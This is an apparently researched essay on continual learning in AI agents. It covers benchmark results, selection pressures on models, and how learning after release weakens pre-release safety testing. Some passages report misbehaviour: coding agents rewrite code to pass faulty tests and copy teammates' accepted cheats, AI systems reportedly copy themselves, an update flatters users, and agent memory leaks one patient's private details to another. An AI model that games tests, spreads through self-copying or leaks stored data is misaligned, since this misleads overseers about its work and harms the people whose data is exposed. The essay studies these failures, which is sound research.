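| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.6 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

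Even the best system gained only about a quarter of what was possible. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Among systems using the same model, this is true of ACE and the two notepads in the table, but not of Mem0, which gained as much as the full history at the same cost. With GPT-5.4, ACE gained less than half as much as the full history and cost more than three times as much. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the table leaves out, the notepad gained slightly more than the full history (9.4 percent versus 6.2), although the margins of error overlap.

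These prices include the work of doing the tasks, so they don't isolate a cost of plasticity as biologists use the term. The full history may also work less well over longer periods, since Asawa notes that the tasks were of medium length and may not have reached the limits of using it.

The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, and none used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Its figures differ slightly from the paper's. The best gain is 24.1 percent, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 is ahead of the full history (22.4 percent versus 18.9 percent).

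Agents often failed to revise early beliefs. They kept relying on wrong ideas about the database even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In the survival task, an agent with a notepad dismissed relevant definitions as belonging to another study. Agents also forgot useful feedback. One lowered a sales forecast that it judged too high, judged the new one too low, and returned to the original number instead of trying one in between.

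Asawa and colleagues measured how well agents reuse old knowledge separately from how well they adapt to new conditions. They measured reuse by the gain on the first task after a change, when only old knowledge can help, and adaptation by the gain on the tasks that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at reusing old knowledge, while the full-history setup and Claude Code adapted best to new conditions. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, had almost no gain on the first task after a change.

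### Tools that agents write for themselves

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can improve by writing their own tools. The models' weights stayed frozen and every game began with an empty context, so an agent inherited only the programs, strategies and notes that earlier instances had saved. In the harder of two chess tests, each model played 16 training games per round against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish. The model then reviewed those games, using full-strength Stockfish's assessment of each move, and revised its files. Its score came from 12 other games that it never reviewed.

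Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent, Claude Opus 5's from 25.0 to 66.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from near zero to 36.9. Several other models hardly improved, and a few got worse. The final scores average the last five rounds, or 60 games, but each starting score comes from only 12 games and has a standard error of about 13 points. The two largest rises are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain.

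The models that improved most did so largely by programming. Sol chose its own moves at first and lost, then wrote a chess engine that chose them for it. After one of its games reached the move limit and counted as a loss, Fable 5 changed its engine to value draws more highly as the limit approached. GPT-5.6 Luna's notes, by contrast, eventually included an instruction to play the first legal move on the list so that it wouldn't run out of model calls.

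Some models saved useful tools but didn't use them. Across both chess tests, Luna ignored its files on about 98 percent of the moves where they were relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 87 percent. Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ignored theirs on 2 to 6 percent. Yet Opus 4.8 improved much less than the other three, so using saved tools isn't enough if the tools are poor or the agent applies them badly.

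It is unclear how much of the improvement came from experience. Each round also gave the model more computing time to work on its programs, and a model that already knows how chess engines work might write a good one without playing. Mery and Kawecki's fruit-fly experiment had a control group that went through the same routine without the quinine. Singh and colleagues suggest an equivalent control for future work, in which a model revises its files for just as long without seeing any results.

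Agent plasticity here means the gain in score on unreviewed games per unit of learning cost, which is narrower than the biological meaning. The calculation fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores, finds the point at which the model has made 90 percent of its total gain, and divides the gain up to that point by the money spent on training games and revisions. The table averages results across chess, Go on a small board, and Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board.

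| Model | Points gained per $1,000 | Cost of 10 points at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | $43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $175 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | $714 |

Fable 5 reached the highest scores, but Sol improved at the lowest cost. Because the measure is in dollars, a developer could raise a model's measured plasticity by cutting its price, without changing how it learns.

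The ranking changed in NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player sees only part of the world and a game can last thousands of moves. Over 41 rounds, Sol's average score fell from about 570 in the first three to about 420 in the last five. Of the six models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 had a statistically reliable rise in score. In one game, Sol's route planner treated an open door as a wall, so Sol declared the level sealed and finished with 119 points. Opus 5.5's program stalled in the same place, but Opus 5.5 used another command to get through the door and eventually scored 15,718.

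A model's ability to learn is therefore hard to express as one number. *ContinualSkillBench* also found that working through related tasks in sequence generally helped, but how much it helped varied widely between models and subjects.

### An unfamiliar board game

Models know chess well from training. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested them on a more obscure game, Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. Models played it up to 30 times and could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted toward their scores. Their scores stayed roughly flat with practice. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started higher.

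The models explored little. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Yet Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current version of the test, which has a measure similar to Continual Learning Bench's gain. The measure is a model's better score from the last two of ten games minus its better score from a run of only two games. In July 2026 the results were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting and other leading models gained two or three.

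Some of this change may come from revisions to the test. Between July and October, Epoch AI clarified the instructions and removed a card that GPT-6 Astra had exploited to get a perfect score in over half its attempts. The best human player had used the same approach, and discovering it could also count as learning, but Epoch AI wanted to measure broader skill.

The test probably still underestimates what agents can learn. Generality Labs audited it and found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

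In both EBR-bench and the agent plasticity experiments, Opus 4.8 learned little and Opus 5.5 learned more. The large chess gains don't contradict the flat scores from July, since the chess agents could write and save programs, while the standard EBR-bench agents had only notes. However, Epoch AI saw no significant improvement when it gave earlier models code execution, so familiarity with chess may also matter.

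### Whether newer models learn better

Singh and colleagues tested three successive generations of Anthropic's Opus models, which allows a comparison within one developer. NetHack is the only game in which they tested all three.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games, points gained per $1,000 | 14 | 233 | Not tested |
| NetHack, average score in first three rounds | 700 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
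| NetHack, average score in last five rounds | 730 | 1,900 | 5,800 |

Each newer model improved more than the last, but this is weak evidence of a trend because three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Singh and colleagues gave each model only one run on NetHack, with new games in every round, so luck and the difficulty of the games affect the differences. They also used a later version of the test software for Opus 5.5 than for the others. Before learning anything, Opus 5.5 scored at least 2.6 times as much as any other model, so its larger improvement may partly reflect greater general ability.

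Models of the same generation can also differ greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity on the board games, while GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reliable improvement. On Continual Learning Bench, Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 percent with its full history, less than the slightly older Sonnet 4.6 did, but the margins of error overlap.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found no consistent trend from older to newer models either. They gave agents a series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each, and compared agents that kept their earlier work with agents that started fresh. Their main score is the average quality of the agent's best solution so far, counted as zero until it has a valid one. Keeping earlier work raised this score by 20.9 points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 7.5 for the newer Opus 5. Among OpenAI's models, the newer one gained more,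 with 6.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 for GPT-5.4.

Agents that take longer to produce a first solution have more to gain on this measure. Sonnet 4.6 produced its first solution 8.6 minutes sooner when it kept its earlier work. If that solution scored 80 out of 100, the earlier start alone would add about 23 points (80 × 8.6/30), slightly more than Sonnet's whole gain. The difference between the two OpenAI models may be noise, since Sol's gain varied by up to 7 points across repeated tests. Across all five agents, the average advantage of experience shrank from 24 points a quarter of the way through a task to 1.2 points at the end.

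The strongest claim of a trend is in *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's research group Seed, which reports that agents' learning speed has doubled roughly every three months among leading models released since September 2025. It uses 134 tasks that each last at least 12 hours. Averaged over all tasks, the best score after t hours closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the highest score the model would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β sets how steep the rise is. Continuing one long run worked better than restarting, so the agents were using their experience. But the curve describes progress within a task and doesn't show whether an agent does better on the next one. A model that writes better code, or simply works faster, would also climb the curve sooner.

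Newer models have become better at working out unfamiliar games. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, came out, every leading model tested scored below 1 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own software, which kept the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Some of the improvement between generations may therefore come from the software around a model, which a developer can change without training a new model.

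## Whether competition selects AI models that keep learning

Some newer AI models improve more with practice than older ones did, but competition may not have selected them for this ability. Developers may have wanted something else, such as programming skill, and improved learning as a side effect. They may also find it cheaper to keep replacing models than to let a released model learn.

The argument that competition favors learning after release has four premises:

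1. Models differ in how well they learn after release.
2. These differences carry over to their successors.
3. People keep, fund and copy the better learners more.
4. Nothing cheaper brings the same benefit.

The first three correspond to the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. The fourth comes from the theory of plasticity, which says a learner must do better than the best fixed strategy for selection to favor it. For AI, the fixed alternative is a series of models that never learn, each soon replaced by a newer one.

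### Variation and inheritance

The first premise is well supported, since even models of the same generation differed greatly in how much they improved with practice. The second premise is harder to assess. A developer can pass on learning ability by training a new model from the old one's weights, reusing its training methods, or keeping the software that manages its memory. But competitors can copy methods and software too. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare such copying to gene exchange between bacteria and argue that natural selection becomes less effective when developers share improvements across lineages.

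Memory features spread in this way. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and Anthropic and Google had added similar features to their assistants by the end of 2025. Learning after release became more common even though no company's models had displaced its competitors'. The second premise therefore seems to hold better for methods of learning than for families of models.

### Who selects, and what they have chosen

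Developers select AI models by deciding which version to release and which to build on, customers by paying for one product over another, and regulators by restricting what companies may sell. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), people still have considerable influence over which AI systems get deployed, funded and replicated.

Several products already change with use:

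| Product | What changes | Who shares the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to code | Weights, every 1.5 to 2 hours | All users |
| Composer, Cursor's coding model | Weights, about every 5 hours | All users |
| Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders | Estimates of the value of each match, continually | The whole service |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Stored details from earlier conversations | One user |
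| Coding agents such as Claude Code | Files of notes and instructions | One user or project |

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that a deployed system should keep learning whenever it still receives a reward signal, using Cursor Tab and Lyft as examples. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. After this training, it showed 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed far fewer. They don't show how much of the benefit came from continual updating, since training once on the same kind of data might have achieved some of it.

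Lyft's evidence is closer to a measure of fitness. In 2021 it introduced a matching system that learns from the outcomes of its own decisions. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available next. The system added over $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems. But the system isn't a language model, and it learns from a huge number of similar decisions whose outcomes are easy to measure.

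*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba among the companies investing heavily in agents that refine their own prompts, tools and memory. It adds that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, so the investment is better evidence of what developers hope will work than of what has worked.

Customer loyalty is ambiguous evidence too. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may stay because it has stored a year of notes, even if it uses them poorly. Persistent memory can help a developer keep customers without creating much pressure for models that learn better.

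### Whether the world is too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make the most general argument for continual learning. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations (Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of* quotes Sutton calling any simulation of the world "microscopic" and saying that synthetic data can't stand in for other people's minds. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the claim, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

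Making models larger may not remove the problem. *The World Is Bigger!* analyzes agents that are part of the world they have to deal with, which limits them whatever their capacity. Such an agent does best by continually changing what it uses its capacity for.

Behdin and colleagues identify four reasons why a deployed system keeps encountering new conditions. Its own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Outside events, such as seasons and market shifts, also change its surroundings. The people in charge revise its goals, and situations arise that never occurred in training. Behdin and colleagues accept that some systems don't need to learn, such as a checkers program that has solved the game and can't improve with more play.

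*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that models trained on enough varied data converge on a common representation of reality. If so, an agent trained in a sufficiently rich simulation could work in the real world without further learning.

Even if Sutton and Javed are right, their hypothesis rules out only a model that stays in use forever. A developer that trains a new model every few months is also updating its approximations. Behdin and colleagues object that retraining only delays the problem, because performance declines until the next version arrives. How much this matters depends on how long the next version takes. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But a new release doesn't necessarily contain new knowledge,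 since its training data may end months before it comes out.

### When replacing the model is cheaper

*Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on "agentic evolution", describes a failure that a new release may not fix. An agent reads a company's server logs to calculate how fast the servers respond. Then someone renames a field in the logs, and the agent starts to fail. It could work out the new format from scratch every time, but this wastes computing power. The paper proposes that a second agent diagnose the failure, write a program to read the new format, test it, and save it only if it passes.

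A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let s be the cost of solving the problem from scratch, L the cost of learning a solution once, and r the cost of each reuse. Over n uses, learning is cheaper when

n > L / (s − r)

Suppose solving the problem from scratch costs $2 each time, writing and testing the program costs $15, and each use of the program costs $0.10. Learning then pays off from the eighth use. If the agent reads the logs once a week and a new model that already understands the format arrives after four weeks, learning costs $15.40 and working from scratch costs $8, so the agent should work from scratch until the new model arrives. But if only one company uses the format, new general models are unlikely to understand it. Over a year of weekly use, learning costs about $20 and working from scratch costs $104.

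Frequent releases therefore reduce the value of learning shared facts, but hardly affect the value of learning local ones. This matches Stephens's conclusion that selection favors learning in animals when they can't inherit the information they need and that information stays useful for long enough. A model can also look up shared facts on the web, and so respond to current conditions without learning anything.

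| What the model has to keep up with | Who it affects | What competition should favor |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts that change over months | Everyone | New releases or web search |
| Shared patterns that change quickly and give plenty of feedback, such as which code edits programmers accept | All users of a product | Online weight updating |
| One company's procedures or one user's preferences | One customer | Persistent memory |
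| Details of the current task | One session | In-context learning |

Existing products broadly fit this table, since those that update their weights share the changes among all users, while those with persistent memory keep changes local. Privacy also favors local learning. Lin and colleagues note that many customers can't let a developer collect their data for central training, but an agent can improve its own tools and notes without sending the data anywhere.

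Developers may have avoided updating a model's weights on one customer's data partly because they can't yet do it well, even if customers would pay for it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh observes that every online learner shipped so far has learned the same thing from a very large number of users. Weight updates need a lot of data, and one customer seldom generates enough. Yet Dwarkesh thinks local knowledge, such as how the parts of an organization fit together, is what a model most needs to learn on the job.

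In-context learning needs much less data than training but much more storage per token. Dwarkesh calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. That is about 35 million times the roughly 0.075 bits per token it stored in its weights during training. At 320 kilobytes per token, a context of a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the weights occupy.

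Dwarkesh also presents the opposing case, that an AI model might not need to change its weights if its context could hold the six months of experience that employees often need to become productive. Newer designs already store context more compactly. He replies that people learn by compressing their experience into general understanding, and he expects models to need something similar. He suggests that by the end of 2027 an agent might work with someone for a week and, if the person approves of the result, distill what it learned into the base model's weights. The week of work requires only better in-context learning, but the distillation would turn local learning into shared learning and raise the privacy problem again.

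### Customers and regulators who prefer fixed models

A company that builds software around a model needs it to keep behaving the same way. Developers therefore sell date-stamped versions, which customers can keep using for some time after a newer one comes out. Individual users can also object to change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers.

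When a model learns from users, a failure can also affect all of them at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people excessively. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Behdin and colleagues report that even Lyft's engineers, whose system succeeded, wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

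Regulators can make learning more expensive for the seller. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially after it goes on sale, but for systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider specified in advance. The EU's 2024 product liability directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Rules like these allow learning but favor learning within limits that the developer can describe beforehand.

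These objections apply most strongly to online weight updating. Lin and colleagues call weight updates opaque and hard to govern, and the updates can also cause forgetting. A saved program or note is easier to read, test and delete. In Lin and colleagues' design, the agent can't alter its saved tools during a task, and a separate step records every proposed change so that people can audit or reverse it. A customer might well want frozen weights and a growing memory in the same product, as long as the customer controls the memory. Notes can still contain mistakes or planted instructions, so their readability helps only if someone checks them.

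The fourth premise is thus doubtful for shared knowledge, where new releases and web search are strong substitutes, but much more plausible for local knowledge. Competition should favor models that use a customer's notes and context well more than models that keep changing their own weights.

### Selected for learning, or for something else

In-context learning could improve from one model generation to the next without anyone selecting for it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates how a trait can become more common this way with a toy that lets only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls collect there, even though the toy selects for size and not color.

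General capability could play the same role as size. Suppose models' learning ability has a correlation of 0.8 with their general capability, and developers keep models whose general capability averages one standard deviation above the mean. Those models' learning ability will then average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, even if nobody measured it.

This explanation fits Dwarkesh's account of the leading laboratories' strategy, in which they train models on millions of tasks with checkable answers and learning within a session improves as a result. But such training can also select for learning directly. An agent fixing a program over many hours succeeds only if it learns from error messages and failed attempts, so rewarding success on long tasks rewards learning within a task. If every training task starts fresh, there is no comparable reward for learning from one task to the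 next.

Developers can select for learning without intending to. Boudry and Friederich cite Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which breeders aim for a particular trait, and unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best. A developer that sets a target for improvement with practice is selecting methodically, while one that keeps whichever model customers prefer may be selecting for learning unconsciously.

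To tell direct selection from a by-product, researchers could use the same kind of regression that biologists use to look for costs of plasticity:

A = b₀ + b₁C + b₂G

A is how much a model's use grows, C is its score when it starts each task fresh, and G is how much its score rises with experience. A positive coefficient on G (b₂) would mean that customers favor better learners among models with the same starting ability. But C and G may be collinear, and price, speed and marketing also affect sales. With only a dozen or so measured models, the regression would probably be inconclusive.

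A better test would be an experiment in which a company randomly assigns customers to one of two versions of a model that perform equally well on first attempts but differ in how much they improve with context, then compares how many customers stay with each. The company could test the value of persistent memory in the same way, by turning it on for only some customers, but it would have to account for those who stay only to keep their saved notes.

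Developers' decisions could also show direct selection for learning, for example if a company delayed a model because it learned poorly, or accepted a lower score on ordinary benchmarks in return for better learning. Some evidence suggests that this isn't yet common for learning across tasks. The newest leading models are missing from Continual Learning Bench's public leaderboard, so their developers don't seem to be competing for a place on it, though they may test the same ability privately.

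### Breeders, ecosystems and domesticated AI

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of competition is natural selection. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it is, because AI systems vary, differ in success and pass on their features. According to Boudry and Friederich, he concluded that competition would favor selfish AI systems that seek dominance, since evolution usually produces selfish organisms.

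Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that the conclusion follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many obedient animals. Biologists usually count a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Current AI is domesticated by this standard, because developers built GPT-5 and it did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

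In their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues made a similar distinction between breeder scenarios and ecosystem scenarios. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem. In this simulation, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved although nobody had selected for them. The researchers think AI development is moving closer to an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an AI model rewrites coding agents and keeps promising new versions. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce.

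Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, selection looks more like ecology than breeding. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who shaped crops and breeds without a central plan. He expects people's different wishes to produce variety, and attributes any harm to those who wanted harmful traits. His comparison suits the competition over learning, because customers want different things and the result may be a range of products, some fixed and some adaptable.

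Another objection is more directly about learning. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeders mostly chose traits that left their control over the animals intact, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may weaken control. Boudry replies that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

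In July 2026 the journal PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument alongside a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). The reply argues that breeding can go wrong because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. The reply also cites reports that AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly told to. It doesn't attribute this copying to evolution, but says it could allow a transition to an ecosystem. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) asks for measurable criteria that regulators could use to recognize when such a transition is under way.

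Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their behavior for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also argues that a deployed model has no reproductive stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. This second claim seems too strong, since people choose models partly by how they behave in tests and conversations. In Lo and Zhao's model of human control, penalties for bad behavior favor real compliance only within a certain range. Penalties that are too weak don't deter bad behavior, and penalties that are too strong favor systems that only appear to comply or that evade control. OpenAI's flattering update was a mild case of a related problem, in which users' approval was a poor guide to what was good for them.

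Dogs are a better comparison than chess programs for models that keep learning. A stronger chess program still only plays chess, but a learner's conduct depends on experiences that its breeder didn't choose. People have long bred some dogs to be easy to train and have mostly kept control of the results. Each dog learns separately, though, whereas a model that updates shared weights from its users' behavior could spread a dangerous habit to all its copies within hours.

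## What learning after release does to a test before release

A dog breeder can watch a puppy for weeks, but its adult behavior also depends on the home it goes to. Testers of an unreleased AI model have the same problem, because they measure only a few points on its reaction norm at one moment. Users will later put the model in contexts that nobody tested, and if the model learns, its responses may also change in the tested ones.

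In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, fruit flies that had evolved better learning chose the same fruits as the control flies until they had tasted something bitter, so a test before then would have missed the difference in learning.

### How much a test result predicts

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 percent of test decisions. After release it learns as Brennan and colleagues' counting agent does, with a prior that carries as much weight as s real experiences. Over the next 100 experiences, breaking the rule pays half the time. The expected violation rate is then

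(0.02s + 50) / (s + 100)

| Prior strength, s | Violation rate in the test | Expected rate after 100 experiences | Experiences needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 26% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 6.4% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 2.5% | 2,000 |

The three models get the same test result but later behave very differently. A longer test of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only confirm the 2 percent figure more precisely for each model.

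After n experiences, the expected rate is a weighted average of the test result and the share of experiences in which breaking the rule paid. The test result has the weight

w = s / (s + n)

After 100 experiences, w is 50 percent for the model with the weakest prior (s = 100), 91 percent for the next (s = 1,000) and 99 percent for the strongest (s = 10,000). If testers have no idea how often violations will be rewarded, they can say only that the rate will lie between 0.02w and 0.02w + (1 − w). That range is 1 to 51 percent for the weakest prior, 1.8 to 10.9 percent for the next and 2 to 3 percent for the strongest. How much a test narrows the range of behavior to expect later therefore depends on how much experience the model will have relative to the strength of its prior. After 10,000 experiences, even the model with the strongest prior could have a rate anywhere from 1 to 51 percent.

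Real models are more complicated, since what they learn in one kind of situation can affect their behavior in others. The calculation is useful mainly because it separates the violation rate from the resistance to change, and an ordinary test measures only the violation rate.

### Predicting from the learning rule

A model with a weak prior can still be predictable. Suppose two models with s = 100 have violation rates of 2 and 20 percent in the test. After 1,000 experiences in which violations are rewarded half the time, their rates are 46 and 47 percent. The test result has become almost irrelevant, but anyone who knew the learning rule and the rewards could have predicted both rates. If violations had been rewarded only 1 percent of the time, the rates would have been 1.1 and 2.7 percent, so a fast learner in a good environment can end up behaving better than it did in the test.

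Behdin and colleagues define a learning rule as a function that takes an agent's history and gives the probability of each policy the agent might then follow. A tester who had the function and the history could calculate the agent's behavior without observing it. For the counting agent, the function is one line of arithmetic. Nobody can write down the function for a language model with a memory, so testers would have to estimate it from experiments.

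The environment is also hard to predict, because the agent's own actions change it. The agent's choices may also determine what it learns. An agent that never breaks a rule may never learn that breaking it is rewarded, while another copy that breaks the rule once by chance may learn this and keep breaking it.

### How consistent animals are

Biologists who test an animal once and want to know how it will behave later use a measure called repeatability:

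R = variance among individuals / (variance among individuals + variance within individuals)

R is 0 if animals don't differ consistently in their behaviour, and 1 if they differ and each one always behaves the same way. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* reports laboratory tests on wild crickets. For shyness, the variance was 0.30 among crickets and 0.90 within individual crickets, so R was 0.30/1.20, or 0.25. R was 0.32 for activity and 0.29 for exploration.

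These values are fairly typical. R averaged 0.37 across 759 published estimates from 98 species. At that value, an animal that scores one standard deviation above average in one test should score only 0.37 standard deviations above average in the next. Knowing the first score narrows the expected spread of the second by about 7 percent (√(1 − 0.37²) ≈ 0.93).

Repeatability was higher when measurements were less than a year apart, at least if we exclude two unusually large studies. Mate preferences were among the least repeatable behaviors, possibly because a female learns from her first test what kinds of males are available and so behaves differently afterward.

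Behavior can depend more on the situation than on the individual. In *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, differences between individuals accounted for 14 percent of the variation in aggression, and differences between social occasions accounted for 27 percent. For retreating from another elephant, the figures were 1 percent and 50 percent. Who else was present would therefore be a better guide to whether an elephant would retreat than its past behavior.

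Averaging several tests gives a better estimate of an animal's usual behavior but doesn't show how a new experience will change that behavior. Testers of AI models have an advantage over biologists because they can give a model some experience, test it, restore it to its exact state at release and try a different experience.

### When one agent sees another cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which labeled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that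 saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The accepted cheat doesn't explain the whole rise from 7 to 94 percent. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents were given this sentence but no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. Some problems may also have led every member of a team to cheat independently.

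Vaid therefore ran another experiment that planted a record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Before either model had seen a cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated less often than Terra, though the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. After both had seen one, GPT-4.1 clearly cheated more often. A developer who chose between them by the first column might therefore pick the worse model for teamwork. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

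Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that a cheat gives later agents both a working method and a sign that cheating is permitted, and that the "rejected" label removes only the sign.

The weights never changed, so the new behavior came entirely from text the agents had read. How long it lasted depended on which text they kept. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

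In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a test using only that problem would not have shown that cheating can spread.

### Memory that builds up in ordinary use

Experience can make an agent less safe even if nobody cheats. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient. When another diabetic patient asks about medication months later, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes the first patient's private details in its reply.

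Counting violations over time wouldn't show whether memory was responsible, because the requests change too. When the researchers ran an agent on old emails from the energy company Enron, violations mounted up even without a memory, as the company approached collapse and its emails became more sensitive. Their method keeps the requests constant:

1. Replay the first part of an agent's work and save a copy of its memory.
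2. Give the agent a fixed set of 40 requests with that memory, without letting it store anything new.
3. Give the same model the same requests with no memory.
4. Count a violation only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without it is safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory.
5. Repeat with a copy of the memory from a later point.

In two simulated offices, violations usually became more common as memory grew. They reached 30 to 50 percent of requests with memory designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 10 to 20 percent when memory was limited to recent events. The researchers chose requests that had caused a violation with at least one design in a pilot run, so these figures do not estimate how often such failures happen in practice. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

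Summaries added their own risks. In one case, an assistant condensed two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

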